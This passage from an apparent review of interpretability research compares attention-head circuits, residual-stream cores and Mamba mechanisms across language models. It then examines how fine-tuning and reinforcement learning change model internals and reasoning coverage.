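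All three models therefore depend on S-inhibition heads by at least one measure. The clearest remaining difference is that only Pythia needs its previous-token heads for IOI. In GPT-2 Small, these heads pass information to the induction heads. Ablating Pythia's induction heads lowered its score by only one point, so in Pythia the information must reach the answer by some other route. One possibility is the duplicate-token heads, which Xu didn't ablate as a separate group on IOI.

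Xu ran similar tests on three other tasks. The table shows the group whose ablation cost each model the most accuracy.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Heads that attend to the starting year, −69 | No group cost more than 1 point | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Successor | Heads that attend to the latest item, −38 | Heads that attend to the latest item, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
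| Variable binding | A mixed group, mostly induction heads, −16 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

Xu concludes that, across four tasks, no two of the twelve task-model combinations share the same decisive group with a similar effect. The variable-binding results are an exception, because ablating previous-token heads removed 41% of the original accuracy in both OLMo and OLMoE.

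Some of the apparent differences are also weak. On greater-than, OLMoE's previous-token heads scored 1.4 points higher than its year-attending heads, a difference of seven prompts out of 500, and the order reverses if the score is the logit difference. On the successor task, the five heads chosen in OLMo are all in layer 0, the first layer, but removing five random heads from that layer lowered the score by 57.5 points on average. In Pythia, removing random groups of heads lowered the score by anywhere from 0 to 73 points, so the 38-point drop from removing the chosen heads isn't clearly unusual.

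Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models build many computations on previous-token heads. The evidence comes from three tasks, including greater-than, in one model. OLMo, which has no experts, also relies most on these heads for variable binding. Xu proposes testing other mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral and DBRX.

### A gap that closes when heads are removed

The variable-binding task also shows how comparing mechanisms can add to comparing scores. On prompts such as "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in", Pythia scored 49%, OLMo 79% and OLMoE 91%. The gap was large enough to suggest that Pythia lacked something the other two models have.

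Xu picked five Pythia heads that attend from the last position to the right city, expecting the model to need them. Ablating all five raised top-1 accuracy to 86.4%, while ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 7.6 points. Ablating any one of the five alone raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points. Since top-1 accuracy can't exceed the preference rate, ablating all five must have raised the preference rate from 73% to at least 86%. Pythia therefore became better at choosing between the two cities, not just more likely to name one.

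The ablation closes 89% of Pythia's gap to OLMoE, by the share-of-the-gap formula, and puts Pythia ahead of OLMo. Most of Pythia's deficit on this template therefore comes from interference rather than a missing computation. Xu selected the heads by their attention, not by their effect on the score, so the gain doesn't come from searching for heads that raised it.

Four of these heads attend mainly to the first token of the prompt, and Xu attributes the interference to this. Many heads in these models do the same when no other token is relevant, and Xu suggests that the resulting output competes with the variable-binding computation. But the heads' roles on IOI suggest another possible cause. One of the five is Pythia's top name-mover candidate on IOI, and two others are among its top S-inhibition candidates. In IOI the model has to avoid the repeated name, while here it has to go back to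 the repeated name, "Anna", and copy the city that follows. Heads that steer the model away from a repeated name would help with the first task and could hurt the second. This guess would be easy to test with a prompt in which no name repeats. Removing these heads from Pythia might also close the gap between the models on this task but open one on IOI, because ablating Pythia's S-inhibition group lowered its IOI score by 33 points.

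### Does grouped-query attention concentrate a circuit?

Venkatesh suggests that one difference between the Pythia and Qwen2.5 model families comes from the type of attention they use. Pythia uses standard attention, in which every head has its own queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine which tokens a head attends to, and the values are the information it copies. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, which saves memory by having several query heads share one set of keys and values.

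Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, until a model lost 80% of its performance. On IOI, this took one ablation in each Qwen2.5 model and two to five in the Pythia models. Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates a circuit into very few heads and that this matters more than a model's size.

However, the ablations differ in size between the two families. According to Venkatesh, ablating one shared head in Qwen2.5 disables all six or seven query heads that use it. The last two columns below account for this difference.

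| Model | Ablations to lose 80% on IOI | Ablations to lose 80% on induction | Largest fall in IOI logit difference from one ablation | Query heads removed | Fall per query head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 0.108 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 0.231 | 1 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 0.772 | 7 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1.860 | 6 | 0.31 |
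| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 0.948 | 7 | 0.14 |

A single ablation does four to eight times as much damage in Qwen2.5 as in the Pythia model of similar rank, but it also removes six or seven times as many query heads, so the damage per query head is similar in the two families. This comparison is rough because the effects of several heads don't simply add up, but it removes most of the evidence that the IOI computation itself uses fewer heads in Qwen2.5. If the induction ablations worked the same way, the six ablations in the larger Qwen2.5 models removed up to 36 and 42 query heads, compared with 22 and 28 in the larger Pythia models.

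The contrast is sharpest for factual recall, such as completing "The capital of France is". In Venkatesh's main results, one ablation was enough in every Qwen2.5 model, while the Pythia models needed 4 to 135. Elsewhere in the paper, however, the figure for Qwen2.5-0.5B is eight. Venkatesh also gave Qwen2.5 the facts as questions and Pythia the facts as sentences to complete.

Another problem is that, in each of the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the same shared head in layer 0 is the most important for both IOI and factual recall. IOI and recalling a capital city have little in common except that the model has to read the prompt, so this head may do some general processing of the input. Venkatesh's control ablated random heads from the middle layers, which did no damage. But Xu's results for OLMo show that removing even random heads from layer 0 can be very destructive. A stricter control would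 ablate the other shared heads in layer 0 and also measure the damage to ordinary text prediction.

This objection doesn't apply to IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose most important head is in the last layer, or to the induction heads, which are mostly in the middle and later layers. Even in these cases, the cause is uncertain. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, and that only a controlled experiment could isolate the effect of attention. That experiment would train two models that differ only in whether they use grouped-query attention. Until then, the safest conclusion is that one ablation can disable more of a grouped-query model, which follows from the design.

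### The same kinds of head in a larger GPT-2

Models from the same family give better evidence of shared types of attention head. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) applied the path patching from the original IOI study to GPT-2 Medium, which has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. They found duplicate-token, induction, S-inhibition and name-mover heads connected in the same way as in GPT-2 Small.

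One type of head has a different effect in the two models. In GPT-2 Small, the negative name movers lower the logit of the right answer. GPT-2 Medium has one active negative head, which attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit of the wrong answer. It is the most important head in the final step. A researcher who only checked whether both models have negative name movers would count this as a match and miss that these heads hurt performance in GPT-2 Small but help in GPT-2 Medium.

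Merullo and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 Medium uses these heads for other tasks. In the Colored Objects task, a prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask for the colour of the pencil. IOI and this task shared 25 of the 32 most important heads. In both, the model detects a repeated word ("John" or "pencil") and uses it to decide what to copy, but the repeated word is the name to avoid in IOI and helps to find the right colour in Colored Objects. The Colored Objects circuit therefore has three heads that gather information from the question, which replace the S-inhibition heads and the negative head.

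GPT-2 Medium was right only 49.6% of the time, although it always named one of the three listed colours. The S-inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% without any new mistakes. Changing only the S-inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%.

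These scores overstate what the model can do unaided, because the researchers identified the wrong colours and made the S-inhibition heads attend to them. The effect on the mover heads is more useful evidence. They attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, so the connection between the two kinds of head also works on a task with quite different sentences. GPT-2 Medium has the parts to exclude wrong colours, but those parts don't get the right input. Merullo and colleagues speculate that information about which object the question concerns reaches the last position too late for the S-inhibition heads to use it. If so, a deeper model could do better with the same kinds of head.

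*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* reports a similar pattern in the Pythia family. As training continued, different attention heads could take over a job, but the overall algorithm stayed the same, and the same kinds of head often appeared in models of other sizes. Both studies looked for kinds of head that researchers had already described in GPT-2 Small, which makes matches easier to find than new mechanisms. Neither study compared independent model families.

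### A shared computation in six models

Schiffman looked for a small set of directions in the residual stream that controls the answer, instead of studying attention heads. The six models were GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, LLaMA-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B.

The method looks for directions that vary between prompts and also affect the answer. For IOI, Schiffman used pairs of prompts that differ only in whether "John" or "Mary" gives the drink. Let each row of the matrix $H$ be the difference between the two activations in a pair, and let each row of $J$ be the gradient of the logit difference. A singular value decomposition,

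$$HJ^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$$

ranks the combinations of the two by strength. The leading $r$ columns of $U$, multiplied by $H^\top$, give $r$ directions in the residual stream. Schiffman calls the space they span an algorithmic core.

If $P$ projects an activation $h$ onto the core and $\mu$ is the average activation, there are three ways to test it:

| Intervention | New activation | Expected result if the core controls the task |
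|---|---|---|
| Keep only the core | $\mu + P(h-\mu)$ | The model still prefers the right name |
| Remove the core | $h - P(h-\mu)$ | The model does no better than chance |
| Flip the core | $h - 2P(h-\mu)$ | The model prefers the wrong name |

Schiffman scored the results by AUC, which is 1 if the model's preference perfectly separates prompts with different right answers, 0.5 at chance, and 0 if the preference is always reversed.

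For subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "is" after "The key to the cabinets", a single direction was enough in every model. Keeping only that direction gave an AUC of at least 0.91, and flipping it gave at most 0.10. Removing it brought the AUC down to between 0.10 and 0.24, well below chance, probably because the other noun in each prompt had the opposite number and the models matched the verb to that noun instead. The prompts' positions along this direction correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 between the GPT-2 models and at 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families.

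IOI was less simple. Flipping a core at the final "to" could reverse the answer, but removing it hardly affected most models, so Schiffman had to include a second core at the repeated name, about a quarter to halfway through the layers. Together the two cores had 16 to 143 dimensions, or 1.6 to 4.8% of the residual stream's width. On new sentences with new names, keeping only these cores preserved an AUC above 0.99, and flipping either one reduced it to below 0.07.

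The most direct evidence of a shared computation comes from the link between the two cores. Schiffman fitted a matrix $A$ that predicts the core at the final "to", $z_E$, from the core at the repeated name, $z_S$:

$$\hat{z}_E = \bar{z}_E + A\,(z_S - \bar{z}_S)$$

where the bars denote averages. When Schiffman replaced $z_S$ with its value from the other prompt in the pair, a model's own matrix predicted 77% of the resulting change in $z_E$, on average. A matrix from a different model predicted 60%. With the prompts shuffled during the translation between models, the figure was about zero.

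The translation is necessary because each model uses its own coordinates. Schiffman fitted linear maps between the models' cores on half of 652 shared prompt pairs and tested the transfer on the other half. The result is evidence that the intermediate states relate to each other in the same way in both models, up to a linear change of coordinates, but not that the models store those states in the same place or that the same heads write them.

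Schiffman's findings can be compatible with Xu's because the residual stream is a sum, so a core is the same whether duplicate-token heads or other heads produced it. Two models could both carry the fact that "John" is the repeated name from one position to the other, but use different kinds of head at each step. The two studies had no models in common, so this remains a hypothesis. Extracting the cores from Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE would test it. If the matrix transferred between Pythia and OLMo as well as it did between Schiffman's models, the different ablation results for Pythia and OLMo would reflect different parts carrying out a similar computation.

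The cores also provide a rough check on Venkatesh's conclusion. The IOI cores took up 1.6 to 4.0% of the residual stream in LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, which use grouped-query attention, and 2.1 to 4.8% in the GPT-2 models, which use standard attention. There is no sign here that grouped-query attention confines the task to a much smaller space. The check is rough because core size is measured in dimensions rather than heads, and because the grouped-query models are also much larger.

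The evidence for a single shared algorithm also has limits. On new prompts, removing both cores still left an AUC of 0.65 to 0.69 in the three largest models, so some information must travel outside the cores. Like ordinary IOI prompts, the pairs can't distinguish a model that discards the repeated name from one that avoids the most recent name, and the two models could have very similar cores. Prompts that repeat both names exposed a mixture of strategies in GPT-2 Small and could distinguish the two rules in the other models too.

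One of Schiffman's experiments suggests that the models differ in detail. One component of the signal at the repeated name depends on whether the first or second name is repeated, and another depends on the names themselves. These components resemble the position and token signals in GPT-2 Small. Changing both reversed the answer in all six models, but the effect of changing only one varied widely. The AUC ranged from 0.45 to 1 for the first component and from 0.31 to 0.98 for the second. The models appear to combine the same two kinds of information with different weights, which would matter on any prompt where the two conflict.

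### Transformers and Mamba

Mamba is a recurrent architecture without attention heads, so it can perform the same computation as a transformer but must use different components. In each Mamba layer, a convolution mixes each token with the few before it, and a fixed-size state carries information between more distant tokens.

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied a 48-layer model with 370 million parameters. It mainly used a harder version of IOI with three names, in which three friends go somewhere, two of them give the third a present, and the right answer is the third friend's name. The model solved about 96% of these.

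When the researchers ablated whole layers, layers 0 and 39 seemed essential. They then blocked the flow of task information between tokens in every layer and restored it one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Every resulting set of layers included layer 39, but only 18% included layer 0. So in most cases layer 0 mattered for processing each token separately, not for connecting the names. Large damage from ablating the first layer is therefore weak evidence that the task's main mechanism is there, and the same concern applies to Venkatesh's larger Qwen2.5 models.

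In layer 39, the convolution moves information about each name one position forward, and the state then carries it to the final token. The researchers averaged the layer's internal activations for each name. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's switched the model's preference to the new name more than 95% of the time. The averages for the first three names were interchangeable, but worked much less well for the names in the second sentence. Some earlier layer must therefore mark a name as a second mention, or at least as part of the second sentence.

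This partly resembles the transformer circuits, where early parts mark the repeated name and later parts use that mark to choose the output. Layer 39 is also about four fifths of the way through the model, close to the depth where Schiffman found the cores at the final token. But Ensign and Garriga-Alonso reverse-engineered only part of the circuit. They don't know how the earlier layers mark the second mentions or how the later layers turn the result into a name, so it is too early to conclude that Mamba uses the same algorithm.

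In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison, looking at features instead of one task. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-160M and a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. The two models share a tokenizer and training data, which removes two of the usual confounds. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature with the most similar activity over a million tokens of text and recorded the correlation between the two.

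| Pythia-160M compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 0.74 |
| Pythia-160M trained from another random seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia-160M, with newly trained autoencoders | 0.81 |

The last two rows are controls for the first. Two dictionaries for the same model don't match perfectly, and a Pythia model from a second training run matches the first only slightly better than Mamba does. Changing the architecture therefore seems to add little to the differences that arise between training runs. The comparison favours Mamba a little, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so twice as many features that could match.

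Features with correlations near 1 were the least informative, because most of them responded to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending, which any language model trained on the same text would need to recognise. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Matching features show that two models represent similar things, but not that they use them in the same way.

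Wang, Ge and colleagues found that Mamba's induction circuit has a similar structure to the one in transformers, except that Mamba often uses its convolution to write a token's information into its state at the *next* position. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso saw the same shift in a larger Mamba model on IOI, so it is probably common to these models rather than specific to either task. A researcher who patched only the name's own position, as is natural in a transformer, could miss the information and wrongly conclude that Mamba doesn't store it.

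## What changes inside a model when fine-tuning raises a capability?

A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same arrangement of layers and heads, so a researcher can run the same circuit in both models or copy activations from one into the other. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) uses both methods to explain why training on arithmetic made a language model better at recalling what is in a box.

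### Seven boxes

The base model was Meta's Llama-7B. Each prompt puts seven objects into boxes labelled with random letters and then asks what one box contains, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, … Box F contains the". The statements name the object before the box and the question reverses that order, so the model can't answer by continuing a phrase it has already seen. Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. Prakash and colleagues call the task entity tracking, but nothing moves between the boxes, so the model only has to recall which object is in which box.

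Llama-7B scored 66% on 500 prompts, and Vicuna-7B, a version fine-tuned on users' conversations with a chatbot, scored 67%. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, both fine-tuned on the same arithmetic problems, scored 82%. Goat's training used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the original weights, while FLoat's changed the weights themselves. Their 16-point lead over Llama is almost six standard errors, even without pairing the models' results on each prompt, so the choice of prompts can't explain it.

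### The circuit in Llama-7B

Prakash and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the answer by path patching. They kept 90 heads and removed the ones that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's accuracy. The remaining 72 form four groups, listed here in the order in which information passes through them:

| Group | Heads | Where they act | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | The first mention of the box in question | Collect information about that statement |
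| Position detectors | 20 | The box's label in the question | Work out where the right object is |
| Position transmitters | 7 | The last token | Bring that position to the end of the prompt |
| Value fetchers | 40 | The last token | Attend to the object at that position and copy it |

Four heads act at more than one place and appear in more than one group, so the groups contain 67 different heads out of the model's 1,024.

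The circuit scored 66%, the same as the full model, when all other heads were replaced by their averages. Random circuits of the same size scored almost zero. But the circuit isn't complete. Ablating the position transmitters lowered the circuit's accuracy to 2% but the full model's only to 23%, so heads outside the circuit can partly replace them.

### What each group carries

To test the proposed jobs, Prakash and colleagues patched heads between prompts for which each hypothesis predicts a different answer. Suppose the model is running on a shortened prompt that puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and then asks about Box X. The right answer is "document". The researchers replace some heads' outputs with those from a prompt about a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C:

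| What the heads might carry | How the other prompt ends | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| The object itself | "Box B contains the" | cup |
| The label of the box | "Box Y contains the" | pot |
| The object's position in the list | "Box C contains the" | cross |

Patching heads one at a time could miss heads that only work together, so the researchers used gradient descent to learn which heads in each group best produced the predicted answer when patched together. All 40 value fetchers carried the object. Five of the seven position transmitters and 14 of the 20 position detectors carried the object's position. The structure readers matched none of the three hypotheses and are named only for their attention pattern.

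Llama-7B seems to find the object mainly by its place in the list, much as GPT-2 Small mostly avoids a position rather than a word in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The same heads performed the same functions in all three fine-tuned models, and the value fetcher heads were more accurate.

"Position" is still a loose description. Prakash and colleagues tried eleven variants, such as adding irrelevant text or an extra box, and patched the position transmitters in each. The model gave the predicted object only 16 to 38% of the time. Irrelevant text had little effect, but mentioning additional boxes before the right one lowered the figure to 20%. They suggest that the model counts the box statements from the beginning. Even if that is right, these heads' outputs must contain other information too, or heads outside the group must also affect the choice.

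### Copying activations between models

Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two prompts. Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching, which uses two models and one prompt:

1. Run Goat-7B on a prompt and store the outputs of one group of heads.
2. Run Llama-7B on the same prompt, but replace the outputs of the same heads with the stored ones.
3. Score Llama-7B's answers, then repeat the procedure for the other groups.

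The heads came from Goat-7B's own circuit, which the researchers found separately. Copying the value fetchers' outputs into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to about that of Goat-7B. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also improved accuracy substantially. The results for FLoat-7B were similar.

Llama-7B can use these outputs, which suggests that fine-tuning left the directions that represent an object or a position largely unchanged. Otherwise, the base model's later layers could not have used the copied vectors.

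However, the value fetchers act at the end of the process, so their outputs already contain Goat-7B's answer. Copying Goat-7B's final logits would also close the whole gap, without showing where the improvement arose. The value fetchers may have improved, or they may just have received better information from earlier parts of Goat-7B.

The position transmitters give better evidence because they carry only a position, so Llama-7B still has to fetch the object with its own heads. Their effect suggests that part of the gain arises before the value fetchers act. A stricter test would copy the fine-tuned heads' *weights* into Llama-7B, so that the heads had to work with the base model's inputs. It would also need a control that copies the same number of other heads from the same layers. Prakash and colleagues don't report such a control for their patching.

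### Why 89% faithfulness explains less than half the gain

The researchers also ran each model's circuit in the other models, ablating every head outside the circuit. The circuits for Goat-7B and FLoat-7B each have 175 heads.

| Heads left intact | Llama-7B | Vicuna-7B | Goat-7B | FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 67% | 82% | 82% |
| Llama-7B's circuit | 66% | 65% | 73% | 72% |
| Goat-7B's circuit | 77% | 76% | 81% | 79% |
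| FLoat-7B's circuit | 69% | 70% | 76% | 82% |

Llama-7B's circuit scores 73% in Goat-7B, compared with 82% for the full model, which gives a faithfulness of 0.89. Prakash and colleagues take this as evidence that the same circuit accounts for most of the performance after fine-tuning. But faithfulness is a fraction of Goat-7B's whole score, while explaining the gap between the models means accounting for the rise from Llama-7B's 66% to 82%. If fine-tuning had left the circuit unchanged, its faithfulness to Goat-7B would still have been 66/82, or 0.80.

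The paper doesn't give a share of the gap, but its accuracies are enough to calculate one. The circuit gained 7 of the 16 points, or 44%. In FLoat-7B it gained 6 points, or 38%. If $f$ is the faithfulness, the two measures are related by

$$\text{share} = 1 - (1-f)\,\frac{s_{\text{strong}}}{s_{\text{strong}} - s_{\text{weak}}}$$

For Goat-7B the fraction is about 5, so each percentage point by which faithfulness falls short of 100% lowers the share by about five points. The closer two models' scores are, the less we can learn about the difference between them from a high faithfulness. The 44% is also imprecise, because the 7-point gain has a standard error of about 3 points without pairing.

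The rest of the gain depends on heads outside Llama-7B's circuit. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning adds components, since the circuit grows from 72 heads to 175. But path patching only ranks the heads, and the researchers chose how many to keep. They started with 90 for Llama-7B and 200 for each arithmetic model, so some of the growth comes from that choice. Each of the larger circuits also lacks about a quarter of the heads in Llama-7B's circuit, but it's unclear whether fine-tuning caused this difference without repeated searches on the same model.

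The 77% in the table is also hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning adds components. When the researchers kept only Goat-7B's 175 heads in Llama-7B, with Llama-7B's original weights, accuracy rose by 11 points, closing 69% of the gap. Evidently, the extra heads were already useful in the base model and some of the ablated heads were interfering. Pythia 1B similarly improved on variable binding when Xu removed five of its heads.

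The size of this effect depends heavily on the choice of heads. FLoat-7B's circuit raised Llama-7B's score by only 3 points, although it works almost as well in Goat-7B as in FLoat-7B. Interference may therefore explain much of the gap or very little of it. There is good evidence that fine-tuning kept the method of finding the object by its position. The evidence is much weaker on whether the gain came from better value fetchers, better position information or less interference. All of this evidence comes from one task and one base model.

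### Steering a base model towards a thinking model

The same question arises for thinking models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them in two main ways. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems whose answers software can check, and training makes its successful attempts more likely. In distillation, it learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger model.

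Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether a base model can already carry out the individual reasoning steps. They first averaged a thinking model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning and trained a very small sparse autoencoder on these averages. The autoencoder sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as breaking down a problem or performing a calculation.

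For each category, they then trained a vector to add to the base model's residual stream. They trained it at the places where the base model would have written a different token from the thinking model, adjusting the vector to make the thinking model's token more likely. They also trained a small network to set how strongly to apply the vector.

The finished hybrid writes its answer as follows:

1. Both models read the text so far and predict the next token.
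2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the thinking model's activations determine the category of reasoning.
4. The researchers add that category's vector to the base model, which then chooses the token.

The team tested nine pairs on GSM8K and two sets of harder mathematics problems. The Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models were trained by reinforcement learning, the R1-Distill models by distillation from DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B by both methods. The three middle columns show accuracy on MATH500, one of the harder sets. The last column shows the share of the gap recovered, averaged over all three problem sets.

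| Base model | Thinking model | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Average share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | −2% |
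| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | −3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-14B | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 20% |

Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of about 76% for reinforcement learning and 11% for distillation. The 11% figure matches their results only if QwQ-32B counts as a distilled model. Without it, the four purely distilled pairs average about 8%.

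The 32B pairs give the cleanest comparison, because ORZ-32B and R1-Distill-32B started from the same base model and ended with similar scores. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation also changes the steps themselves. They acknowledge that their vectors may instead be worse at capturing what distillation changes. A distilled model imitates another model's writing style, and a dozen vectors may be too few to reproduce that style.

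### How much help does the thinking model give?

In the hybrid, a complete thinking model runs alongside the base model, determines where it needs steering and selects the type of step. The steering vectors and their strengths also come from training on the thinking model's solutions.

Controls on ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B show how much these choices matter. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500.

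| Change to the hybrid | ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B |
|---|---|
| Random category instead of the thinking model's choice | 20 to 28% recovered |
| Random vectors of the same length | −28% and −13% |
| Random places instead of points of disagreement | −8% and 28% |

A push therefore works only if it is toward roughly the right type of step and at roughly the right place. The hybrid gets both the type and the place from the thinking model.

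In the ORZ pairs, the hybrid steered only about 5 to 12% of the tokens. Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few interventions can't contain enough information to produce the right answers. But if 60 tokens of a 500-token solution are steered, and each is assigned one of 15 categories, those choices can contain up to 60 × log₂ 15, or about 234 bits, while a three-digit answer takes only about 10. Nothing suggests that the choices spell out answers in this way, but they could contain much of the plan for solving the problem, and making that plan may be the harder part.

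Some of the gap may come from the prompts rather than from reasoning ability. The thinking models were told to reason step by step, while the base models saw only the question and "A:". Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.9% on MATH500 in this set-up but 34.5% in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of repeated sampling. The two studies used different prompts, sampling settings and grading. If these differences can move a base model's score by 29 points, steering may recover part of the gap by making the base model write out its work. Giving both models the same prompt, including the instruction, would show how much of the gap this explains.

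### Many attempts from the same model

Yue and colleagues asked whether the base model could already solve the problems that reinforcement learning seems to teach. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. With $n$ sampled attempts at a problem, $c$ of them correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. So if reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, it should raise pass@1 and leave pass@256 about the same.

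On 821 test problems from Omni-MATH, a set of difficult competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B produced these results:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The success rate on a single attempt almost tripled, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell by about 5 points, slightly more than two standard errors when the results are treated as unpaired. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other model families and in programming and visual problems.

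In two comparisons, nearly all the problems that a trained model solved were ones its starting model could also solve. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which were among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model could also solve 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

Reinforcement learning does not always reduce coverage. Six versions of it all raised pass@256 on MATH500 by one to six problems out of 500, though the base model had already solved 96% and had little room to improve. On Omni-MATH, all six stayed within about two points of the base model's pass@256 after shorter training. The loss of coverage is therefore clearest after longer training.

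Lucky guesses could also inflate the base model's score. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, but the corresponding check on AIME covered only six problems. Validity can also be difficult to judge. In one AIME solution that they print as correct, the base model sets up the right equation but adds four numbers and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then uses 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, and it reaches the right answer, 73.

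Finally, they checked how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. The base model gave them probabilities typical of its own more likely answers. This supports their view that the solutions were already available to the base model, but the test covered only two problems.

By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' result. The two studies used quite different methods, but they aren't fully independent, since all of Venhoff's purely reinforcement-trained pairs and most of Yue's come from the Qwen2.5 family. Those base models may have seen an unusual amount of mathematical reasoning in training.

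### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why standard training might stay within the base model's limits. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at each problem and gives each attempt an advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

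where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the reward teaches the model nothing from that problem. The hardest problems therefore contribute least.

One method finds problems at the edge of the model's ability and trains the model on a few solutions written by a teacher before continuing with reinforcement learning. It selects 20 such problems in each of three rounds. Across five starting models, the method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while standard reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

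This shows that a small amount of outside help can extend the range of problems a model solves. It is consistent with Yue and colleagues' earlier finding that solutions from a stronger model can do the same. Cai's method combines both kinds of training, so its gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

Other replies challenge the original claim more directly. Cai and colleagues cite studies in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded the set of problems a model could solve. If those results hold up, the decline over Yue's 450 steps reflects a particular way of training rather than a general limit. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training could surpass the base model. Cai and colleagues also cite studies that find a benefit when the reasoning is scored as well as the final answer. Scoring the reasoning could change the comparison because a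 flawed solution can still reach the right answer, as the one with two cancelling errors did.

The dispute also depends on what counts as an ability. Suppose a base model gets each step of a ten-step task right 30% of the time. It would complete the whole task about once in 170,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the task 35% of the time. Every step was already possible, but the model can now complete a task that it couldn't in practice before. Pass@256 on short competition problems may miss gains of this kind, which would matter more on long tasks.

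### New heads or newly detected heads?

If reinforcement learning mainly makes existing solutions more frequent, it should change a model's circuits less than distillation does. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) reports such a difference, using EAP-IG to find circuits before and after training. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on written solutions, many new attention heads entered the circuit and most stayed. Under GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, heads entered and dropped out of the circuit as the reward rose and fell, and only a few new heads remained at the end. In a small Llama model, however, GRPO also added many heads.

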